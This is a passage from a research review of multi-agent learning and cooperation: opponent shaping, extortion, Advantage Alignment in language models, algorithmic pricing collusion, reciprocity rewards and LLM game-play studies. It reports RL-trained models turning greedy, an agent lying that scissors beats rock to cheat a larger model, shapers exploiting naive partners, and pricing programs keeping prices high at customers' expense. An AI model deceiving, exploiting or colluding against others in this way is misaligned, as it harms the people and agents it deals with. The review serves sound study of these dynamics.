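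Extortion is therefore an intermediate stage on the way to cooperation, and agents need suitable partners to reach it. Meulemans and colleagues found that cooperation emerged when a group contained both naive and learning-aware agents. The learning-aware agents learned to extort by training with naive learners, and this kept them out of mutual defection. They then moved from extortion to cooperation by training with one another. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents never escaped defection. No agent in these groups updated its strategy during a series of episodes, so none could learn how its play affected another's learning.

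The same account explains LOLA. A LOLA agent models its partner taking naive learning steps, starting from the partner's current strategy, which may itself be extortionate. With a few modeled steps, the agent learns both how to influence a naive learner and how to respond to an extorter. Meulemans and colleagues predicted that with many steps the agent would no longer learn how to respond to an extorter, because the modeled partner would drift too far from the real one. As they predicted, LOLA agents that modeled many steps in their simulations kept trying to extort each other and earned little.

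Meulemans and colleagues also trained neural networks in a game where two agents pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a polluted river. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained by earlier methods did, but they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The agents were not told whether a partner was naive or learning-aware, so they had to infer this from its behaviour. A designer still had to create the two kinds of agent and have one update much less often than the other.

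### Cooperation from a varied set of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this requirement. Their agents all learn in the same way but meet varied partners. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five probabilities are drawn at random. Each game lasts 100 rounds. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it faces and must infer this from the moves.

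Each learning agent is a small recurrent neural network that processes the game round by round and keeps a running summary of what has happened. Its weights change only between games, through training, but it can change its play during a game in response to this summary. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first was a standard form of reinforcement learning that treats other agents as part of the environment, as a naive learner does. In the second, which they designed, the network learns to predict moves and rewards, simulates the next 15 rounds, and shifts its play towards moves that did better in the simulation. They first trained this network on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. Under both methods, agents that trained with the mixed set of partners came to cooperate with each other.

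To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When they tested it against particular strategies, it found the best reply within a single game, in effect learning to adjust to its partner over a few rounds rather than over many training updates.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, playing so that the frozen agent's search for a best reply led it to cooperate on unequal terms. Learning-aware agents do the same to naive learners. The payoffs for T, R, P and S were 2, 1, 0 and −1. The extorter earned about 0.9 a round under the predictive method and about 1.25 under standard reinforcement learning, compared with the 1 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

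Finally, two agents with extortionate strategies trained against each other. Within each game, each agent's play drew the other towards cooperation, and training reinforced this change between games until cooperation became their usual behaviour. In the full experiment these stages happen together, with each agent acting as a naive learner within a game and a learning-aware agent across games. The fixed strategies make it worthwhile to keep adapting during a game, this adaptability leaves an agent open to extortion, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

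Weis and colleagues tested this account by removing one ingredient at a time. When they removed the fixed strategies, so that the agents met only other learners, the agents ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, they also replaced the initial training games with random moves, which changed two things at once. The standard method had no initial training, and its agents also defected.

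In the other test, the fixed strategies remained, but each agent was told at the start of a game either the exact probabilities of its partner's fixed strategy or that its partner was another learner. The agents again ended up defecting against each other. An agent no longer had to work out its partner's strategy during the game, and could simply defect whenever it was told that the partner was another learner. So cooperation here required uncertainty about the partner, much as generosity to strangers required uncertainty about future meetings in the simulations by Delton and colleagues.

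The agents cooperated selectively. When they identified a partner as playing a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat, they mostly defected. They had learned to cooperate where defection would lower their own payoff, rather than to be generous in general.

The evidence comes from one two-player game and from networks with only 128 units in their memory layer. Cooperation was also less stable when Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other with standard reinforcement learning. Some runs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. The fixed length of 100 rounds should in theory allow backward induction, but Weis and colleagues relied on their networks being too small to exploit it. They suggest, but did not test, that large language models could learn cooperation in the same way, since these models already adapt to what they read and train on varied material.

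### Shaping applied to language models

Unlike these small networks, language models start with habits learned from human writing, which often include cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such habits survive ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. All of them became greedy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it.

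Another game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round the two players divide a pile of coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Privately dealt rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values the coins more, so the players have to exchange messages to find out. Both do best over many rounds if they are honest and let whoever values the coins more take them all. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

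Piche and colleagues replaced the ordinary training rule with one called Advantage Alignment. An agent's advantage, written A, is how much better a move turned out for that agent than expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens agent 1's move in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment strengthens it in proportion to

A₁(t) + βδ · A₂(t) · [sum over earlier rounds k of δ^(t−k) A₁(k)],

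where δ discounts more distant rounds and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum in brackets is positive and training strengthens moves that benefit agent 2. If agent 1 has done worse than expected, training strengthens moves that harm agent 2. Earlier researchers derived this rule by assuming that the partner tends to choose moves with a higher long-run payoff. The result closely resembles reciprocity, so the training rule itself supplies much of the pattern that agents in the Weis experiments had to discover.

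The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trained the unconditional cooperators by rewarding each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Agent | Reward with its own kind | Reward against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

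The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but lost little to greedy partners. They also took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators. Piche and colleagues then froze one agent and trained a new one against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The new agent learned to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, but it learned to cheat when paired with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI running with little reasoning. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

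Varied partners helped here too, but were not enough. Each agent trained partly against older versions of itself. Without these older versions, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended up greedy in a bargaining game without messages. Agents that trained against older versions but without the added term ended up greedy in every run of all three games. Older versions of the same agent are probably much less varied than the random strategies that Weis and colleagues used, so these results do not refute their account.

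Advantage Alignment is also unreliable. Two of eight training runs with a Qwen model ended in greedy behavior, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. The method also requires the partner's advantages during training, although not afterwards. A single developer training both sides can supply them, but competing companies might not share them.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that shaping can harm a partner. They trained two copies of a small Google model, gemma-2-2b-it, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of all outcomes so far. When two naive learners played each other, they ended in mutual defection with 1 point each. When a shaper played a naive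 learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and the naive learner 0.10.

This is harsher than extortion as Press and Dyson defined it. An extorter's partner never does worse than under mutual defection, whereas this partner earned less than the 1 point a round it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper first cooperated often and then cut back in stages, while its partner continued to cooperate. Training had therefore led the naive learner to a strategy far from a best reply.

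When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it valued mutual cooperation most, the shaper led its naive partner into mutual cooperation, and the partner earned 2.86 points. When the shaper instead received the sum of both players' payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. These experiments paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they correspond to the first stage that Meulemans and colleagues described, where extortion is the expected result. They did not test whether two such shapers would lead each other to cooperate.

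### Pricing programs that appear to punish

Competing sellers face a social dilemma because each can gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned strategy of punishment followed by renewed cooperation.

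The programs used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates. In the basic version there were two sellers and 15 possible prices, so the last pair of prices could take 225 values. For each of these situations s and each price a that it could charge next, a program stored an estimate Q(s, a) of its long-run profit. After charging a price, it updated one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + δ × highest estimate in the new situation],

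with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. It mixed the best-looking choice with random ones much as the agents of Leibo and colleagues did, except that the share of random prices fell towards zero.

These programs were naive learners, meaning that neither modelled the other's learning, so their high prices need explaining. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) notes that a program can punish its rival only if it can base its price on the rival's last price. But memory alone is not enough, because the naive learners that Foerster and colleagues trained also remembered the last round and still defected.

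A likely explanation is that Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price a program actually charged. While both programs are still experimenting, one may form too low an estimate for a lower price. Once it rarely picks prices at random, it stops trying that price, so the estimate stays wrong. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes the high prices to these uncorrected estimates. It cites earlier simulations in which programs learned to price competitively when they also updated the estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports that the high prices disappear if the programs explore enough.

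If lock-in is the cause, the apparent punishment may not be keeping prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this with 1,024 pairs of programs. After training, they switched learning off and examined the strategies in the tables. They confirmed the original pattern. When they forced one program to undercut its rival for one period, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both programs returned to their earlier pricing in 98 per cent of pairs.

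They then forced one program to raise its price instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival again cut its price before both returned to their earlier level. Other researchers had already found this reaction to price rises. It looks unlike tit-for-tat, which responds to a more cooperative move with cooperation. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

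Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable departure from the usual prices against each program's fixed strategy. A single period of undercutting usually lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best departure raised profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. The programs therefore kept their prices high because they never tried the profitable departures, not because their reactions made all undercutting unprofitable.

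The high prices also depended on which programs were paired. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, the original pairs averaged 0.67. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the average fell to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they rematched programs and let them keep learning, although those programs then partly recovered their coordination. If the programs had learned a general disposition to reciprocate, prices should have stayed higher with new partners.

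Some of this criticism depends on what counts as punishment. A strategy can deter undercutting even if it responds to every departure from the usual price, including a rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this. They also do not dispute Calvano and colleagues' finding that in about half of the original runs, neither program could gain by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. But in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, at least one program could gain this way in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. This is stronger evidence against deterrence than the programs' reaction to price rises.

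Sellers that keep prices high together gain at their customers' expense, whether they do so through threats or because their programs have stopped experimenting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that the prices harm consumers, not the strategies behind them. It also notes that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning in commercial pricing. Data from German petrol stations nevertheless suggest that pricing software can weaken competition. After stations adopted it, profit margins rose only in markets with more than one station, which would be surprising if the software only helped each station judge its customers better.

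## Building reciprocity into an agent's reward

Most of the learning agents described so far received only their own payoffs as reward, and any reciprocity came from how they learned or whom they met. A designer can also change what the agent is rewarded for. The simplest change is to reward each agent for the sum of everyone's payoffs, but this produces the unconditional cooperators that greedy partners exploited in the experiments by Piche and colleagues. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, add that an agent that earns reward from other agents' work may stop working, and that in many real settings an agent can't observe what others earn.

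Designers have looked for rewards that favour cooperation only with partners who cooperate. They usually add an intrinsic reward, computed inside the agent, to the payoff from the game.

### Matching how nicely a partner behaves

Eccles and colleagues trained two kinds of agent together. Innovators maximised their own payoff. Each imitator received its own payoff minus a penalty for treating an innovator better or worse than the innovator had treated it.

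To compute the penalty, an imitator needs a measure of how nice an action is. Let V(s) be the future payoff that the imitator can expect when the innovator is in situation s, and let Q(s, a) be what it can expect once the innovator has taken action a there. The niceness of the action is

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The imitator adds up the niceness of each agent's actions, giving older actions less weight, to get a total N for each. Its intrinsic reward is −(N of its own actions − N of the innovator's actions)². The faster the weights shrink, the sooner the imitator forgives.

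The imitator learns this measure by watching how the innovator's actions affect its own payoff. It then applies the measure to its own actions, as if the two had changed places, so it never has to see the innovator's payoff. This works only when both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs. The estimates are also poor for actions the innovator rarely takes, so Eccles and colleagues added a penalty for choosing them. In a simpler version of the imitator, they replaced the learned measure with a hand-chosen count, such as the amount of waste an agent had cleaned up.

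They first tried both versions in the game with red and blue coins. The learned measure scored taking a coin of the other agent's colour at −0.35 on average and everything else at roughly zero, which is correct for this game. Pairs with an imitator earned more than pairs of selfish agents.

They then put one innovator with four imitators in two larger games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. The innovator learned to clean the river regularly, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so fast picking destroys the supply. Selfish groups picked most of their apples early in each episode, while groups with imitators spread the picking out and collected more. In both games the innovator had a selfish reason to behave well, because the four imitators would soon copy any bad behaviour.

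Eccles and colleagues removed this incentive by taking a cooperative innovator from Cleanup and letting several copies of it go on learning without imitators. The copies' contributions to cleaning quickly fell.

In the coin game, an older method by Lerer and Peysakhovich came closer to full cooperation than the method by Eccles and colleagues. The older method learns a cooperative policy and a selfish one in advance, then switches between them depending on what the partner does. Eccles and colleagues think a partner can learn more easily from this abrupt response than from gradual matching. Their method has the advantage in games like Cleanup, where pure cooperation or pure defection is hard to define beforehand.

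### Keeping an account with the partner

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running account of help and harm. They measure an action's influence on another player as the difference between that player's expected return after the action and its expected return averaged over the actions the actor tends to take.

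Let I_P(t) be the partner's influence on the Reciprocator in round t, and I_R(t) the Reciprocator's influence on the partner. The influence balance is

B(t) = B(t − 1) + I_P(t) − I_R(t).

A positive balance means that the Reciprocator owes the partner something, and a negative balance means the reverse. In each round the Reciprocator receives its payoff plus a weighted reciprocal reward:

reciprocal reward in round t = B(t − 1) × I_R(t).

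The product is positive when the two factors have the same sign, so the agent earns a reward for helping a partner when the balance is positive and for harming a partner when it is negative.

For example, take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, ignore effects on later rounds, and suppose that each player usually cooperates half the time. A cooperator then expects 1.5 points, and a defector expects 3. In round 1 the Reciprocator cooperates and the partner defects. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of 1.5, so the partner's influence is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of 3, so the Reciprocator's influence is +2. In round 2 the Reciprocator defects and the partner cooperates.

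| Round | Reciprocator | Partner | I_P | I_R | Reciprocal reward | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | −1.5 | +2 | 0 × 2 = 0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | D | C | +2 | −1.5 | −3.5 × −1.5 = +5.25 | 0 |

One retaliation returns the balance to zero. If the Reciprocator had cooperated in round 2 instead, its reciprocal reward would have been −5.25 and the balance would have stayed at −3.5. The reciprocal reward also discourages repeated unprovoked defection. If the Reciprocator defects on a cooperating partner when the balance is zero, the balance rises to +3.5, and a second such defection brings a reciprocal reward of −5.25.

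Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The table shows what each kind of agent and a naive learner scored against each other. MFOS is an opponent-shaping method in which the agent learns over many repeated training runs against its partner.

| Agent | Agent's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
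|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator led the naive learner to cooperate on almost equal terms, while MFOS kept nearly all the gain. Against the Reciprocator, MFOS scored only slightly higher, with −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In the coin game, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect coins of their own colours.

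The Reciprocator needs to observe its partner's rewards, but it needs no information about how the partner learns. A partner could manipulate it by shifting its baseline, which is its estimate of the partner's usual behaviour. If the baseline followed the partner's latest play, the partner could defect for a while, and the Reciprocator would then count ordinary cooperation as a favour. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by estimating the baseline from many past episodes.

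Another weakness is that successful cooperation can lead the Reciprocator to defect. When a naive partner cooperates so reliably that its moves are fully predictable, its measured influence falls to zero because it never departs from its usual behaviour. The Reciprocator's own payoff then dominates, and it starts to defect. These defections build up a debt to the partner, the reciprocal reward turns negative, and the Reciprocator goes back to cooperating. Zhou and colleagues observed these swings when agents learned from sampled games. How far the Reciprocator favours its own payoff depends on a weight that they set by hand.

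### Estimating a partner's payoff from one's own

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, wanted an agent that sees only its own rewards. They left the reward unchanged and altered how the agent values its actions. Such an agent already learns Q(own action, partner's action), an estimate of its own return. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, or RQA, also trains a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each possible action. The agent then chooses by

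Q(own action, partner's response) + α × Q(partner's response, own action).

The last term swaps the two players, so it estimates what the agent would earn in the partner's place. In a single round with α = 1 and the payoffs Morri and colleagues used (4, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6, and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4, and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases, as it would for any α above 1/3.

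When two such agents played each other, they reached the best joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and two other simple games. They did so even when the two players' payoffs differed in size, as long as the order of the outcomes was the same. But the agents were as easy to exploit as the calculation suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma against an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 points and the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

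Morri and colleagues therefore added a hostile policy, which uses the same formula with a minus sign before α, and a rule for switching between the two policies. The agent starts out cooperating and keeps a running total of how much less the partner's moves have been worth than a cooperative partner's would have been. When this total passes a threshold, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation. The designers wrote this switching rule, which resembles tit-for-tat, and the agent learned only the two policies and the estimates.

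The table gives the two players' combined payoff. In the stag hunt, players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone loses. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number, and a player who names slightly less than their partner gets a bonus.

| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO with switching RQA agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
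| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

Both agents were still learning in these games. The traveller's dilemma result rose to 19.3 with an RQA agent whose policies Morri and colleagues had already trained and frozen.

Switching helped less in a small version of the river-cleaning game, where agents can also temporarily disable each other with a beam. Two PPO agents earned a combined 14, compared with 16 for a PPO agent and a switching agent, and 18 for a PPO agent and one that only cooperated. The order is uncertain because there were only five runs, with a large spread. The switching agent fired its beam far more often, and a disabled partner can't clean, so punishment hurts both players when they both depend on that partner's work.

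Morri and colleagues restricted RQA to two players. With only two, the agent knows who defected and can punish that player. In a larger group, it would have to work out who was responsible for a loss and find a way to punish only that player.

### Caring about partners who care in return

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed an agent that reciprocates someone's values instead of that person's last move. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), they define the Bayesian Reciprocator by what it tries to maximise:

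U_i = R_i + Σ_j R_j × B_ij.

Here R_i is the agent's own payoff, R_j is another player's payoff, and B_ij is the probability the agent assigns to player j having this same utility function. The agent values player j's payoff as much as its own when B_ij is 1 and ignores it when B_ij is 0.

In a game where a player can give up 1 so that another player gains 3, the Bayesian Reciprocator gives when 3B is more than 1, meaning its belief B is above 1/3. It starts with a belief of 1/2, so it gives. It then updates B by Bayes' rule, based on how likely each type of player would have been to act as the partner did.

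Suppose it allows two other types, altruists who always value others fully and selfish players who never do, each with a starting probability of 1/4. Suppose also that players do the opposite of what they intend one time in twenty. If the partner keeps its money at the first opportunity, the belief that it is a fellow reciprocator falls from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 9 per cent,

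and giving stops. But if earlier exchanges had raised that belief to 95 per cent, with the rest split equally between the other types, the same refusal would lower it only to about 66 per cent, and giving would continue. The agent treats a lapse by a trusted partner as a probable accident. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at a fixed rate however long the partners have cooperated.

A partner's refusal may also be justified if the partner was responding to an earlier refusal. To judge this, the agent has to estimate what the partner believes about it, which depends on what the partner thinks the agent believes, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having the agent assume that two players who saw the same events draw the conclusions a neutral observer would. The agent then needs only one set of beliefs for each group of players who saw the same events. In the worst case,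 however, the number of such groups doubles with every added player.

The Bayesian Reciprocator competed against classical strategies including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, an extortion strategy, unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, and Forgiver, which retaliates once and then cooperates again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations in which players tended to copy strategies that earned more. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, win-stay-lose-shift was the most common strategy when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver when they took turns, but only in long games with few errors or large benefits from cooperation. Under other conditions, unconditional defection prevailed. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was added, it became the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested. The classical strategies failed to sustain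 cooperation once more than about one action in ten was an error, while the Bayesian Reciprocator sustained it at two to three times that error rate.

The same agent relies on payoffs rather than on moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", so it also worked when every round was a new game with different options and stakes. In these changing games, it needed at least three rounds with the same partner to outperform selfish players. In games where players met only once and judged others by watching them, selfish players won if observers misread at least 7.5 per cent of actions.

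The Bayesian Reciprocator had a considerable advantage in these simulations because its starting beliefs covered exactly the types of player in the population. It also gives weight only to the payoffs of partners of its own type, so once it is sure that a partner is an unconditional altruist, it will accept help without returning it.

### Moral rewards for a language model

Tennant and colleagues (2024) applied explicit rewards of this sort to a small language model, the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote values from two traditions in moral philosophy as reward functions, whereas developers commonly train models on people's preferences between replies, which leaves the underlying values implicit.

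Their deontological reward penalises the model for defecting on a partner who has just cooperated, while their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that sum is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. The utilitarian reward therefore favours cooperation whatever the partner does, which leaves the model open to exploitation. The deontological penalty doesn't apply after a partner has defected, so when combined with the model's own payoff, it can favour something close to tit-for-tat.

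Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on its own payoffs until it played selfishly. When they switched to a moral reward, the model unlearned the selfish strategy. Further training can presumably remove a moral strategy too. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple two-player games.

*MoralReason* (2025) disputes how much this transfer proves. It argues that the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training game, so the model may not have learned anything general. It adds that the training rewarded only the model's final choices, which makes it hard to tell how the model reached them.

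*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o without using rewards. It used economic formulas to calculate what a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated one would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained the model to give those answers. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it requires that the right answers can be calculated beforehand. Relying on the situation to bring out moral behaviour, without such training, is less dependable. In the repeated games of *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models often failed to act morally even when the moral stakes were explicit, particularly if acting morally lowered their payoff.

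The most direct test of transfer so far is *Pedagogical Games* (2026), which trained models on purely numerical games with no moral language and included unrelated interactive settings in its tests. Fine-tuning with moral rewards reduced harmful actions in those settings by up to 35 per cent, but only when the model had trained on repeated public goods games that suited its ability. This is some evidence that moral rewards can change a model's behaviour beyond the games it trained on. However, training on two-player reciprocity games, the kind that Tennant and colleagues used, produced no such transfer.

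### Letting selection choose the reward

In all of these methods, a person decided what the agent should value. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) instead used simulated natural selection to determine those values. It studied games like Cleanup and Harvest, where selfish behaviour benefits the agent immediately but harms the group later.

Each agent has a reward network and a policy network. The reward network produces an intrinsic reward from what is happening to the players, and the policy network learns by reinforcement to maximise this reward together with the payoff from the game. Learning changes the policy over many episodes. Selection works more slowly, copying successful reward networks with small random changes.

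If selection acted only on individual success, helpful motivations would tend to die out, the same problem that strong reciprocity faces in people. Separating the reward network from the policy allows a solution similar to group selection, in which reward networks can compete on how well the whole group does while policies compete on what each agent earns. The result need not be reciprocity, because selection at the group level favours any motivation that raises the group's payoffs.

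The reward network is the inherited part of the agent's disposition, although it passes between generations of programs and not through genes. It determines what the agent finds rewarding, as an inherited liking for sugar does in people, and the agent learns how to get those rewards through reinforcement learning. Trivers made a similar division between inherited emotions and learning. Someone could replace the agent's reward network directly, but its behaviour would change only with further training, because the policy network selects its moves.

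## How language models answer cooperation and defection

Most people who use a language model as an agent use it as its developer released it, without training it for social dilemmas. Its tendencies to cooperate or defect come from the human writing it was trained on and from later fine-tuning. Researchers measure these tendencies by describing a game in the prompt, asking for a move, adding the result to the prompt and asking for the next move.

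Akata and colleagues reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that GPT-4 usually stopped cooperating for the rest of the game after its partner defected once. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found in *Nicer than humans* (2025) that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people usually are.

### Cooperation rates in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten games measure cooperation. They include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and a game in which diners who split the bill gain by ordering the expensive dish. The other games test skills such as coordination, bidding and bargaining.

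Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. It labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F because words like "cooperate" might influence the choice. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, five times in each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once in each combination.

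The models performed similarly in the coordination and competition games, but in the ten cooperation games the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares this range with an average of about 37 per cent for people in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. But the models' games had a known length of ten rounds, which gives any player more reason to cooperate.

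The models also faced different partners, and a model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its partners do. After the first round, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated on the previous move 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time overall and about 37 per cent after the first round. If it had met Opus's mixture of moves and responded to each kind as it did before, its expected rate after the first round would have been about 51 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent for Opus. Partners could therefore account for nearly half of the gap between the two models. The true share is probably smaller, because strategies like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a cooperative model, so some of the cooperation Opus met was a response to its own. GPT-5 Nano would cooperate less than 2 per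 cent of the time with either mixture.

Two of the four prisoner's dilemmas also make it less clear what counts as cooperation, because players can do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other. Affonso set R = 3 and S = 0 in both, and raised T to 6 in one and 7 in the other. Players who take turns average 3 points a round at T = 6, the same as from steady cooperation, and 3.5 at T = 7.

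The evidence for a general developer effect on cooperation is weak, although Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor. The four larger Claude models have cooperation rates within 2.5 percentage points of one another, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8. Grouping the 25 rates by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of their variance, while seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average.

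The study's trial counts are inconsistent. Its methods section gives 54,560 trials for the sixteen cheaper models and about 3,300 for the nine larger ones, almost 6,000 more than the stated total of 51,906. The supplement's list of models gives 47,969 and 3,937, which add up to the stated total. The figure of 3,300 matches the count for the larger models without Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was probably calculated before they were added.

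Even in the corrected list, the sixteen cheaper models have between 1,529 and 4,532 trials each, although all should have played equally often. In descending order, the counts fall by an average of 200 from one model to the next, close to the 190 trials (38 games, five times each) that one pair of models should have played. The analysis probably counts each pairing for only one of its two models. If so, the cheaper models' cooperation rates come from different sets of partners, and small differences between the rates are hard to interpret.

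### Reciprocation and forgiveness

Reciprocation and forgiveness rates allow a fairer comparison. The table gives both, in per cent, for some of the models that Affonso tested.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | Grudge-holder |
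| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 5.1 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | Strict reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |

Affonso describes four main types. Strict reciprocators usually return cooperation and rarely forgive defection. Grudge-holders also return cooperation but forgive less than 3 per cent of defections. Unconditional defectors hardly ever cooperate, and anti-reciprocators cooperate more after a defection than after cooperation. The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators for models in between. These boundaries are loose. GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

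Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger. A forgiveness rate near zero cannot establish this, because tit-for-tat also has a rate of zero. The two strategies differ only after a defector returns to cooperation, so telling them apart would require splitting the reciprocation rate by the model's own previous move.

Affonso also argues that forgiving 4 to 9 per cent of defections keeps the Claude models from getting stuck in mutual defection. In a ten-round game, those rates are too low to help much. If two players follow tit-for-tat but forgive 4.5 per cent of defections, a single mistake leads to about 21 retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. At 8.8 per cent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average is about ten.

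Affonso says Llama's pattern matches no known strategy. However, a noisy version of win-stay-lose-shift could produce it. A player that follows this rule but mostly defects will cooperate more often after its partner defects, because it switches to cooperation only when defecting has earned a low payoff.

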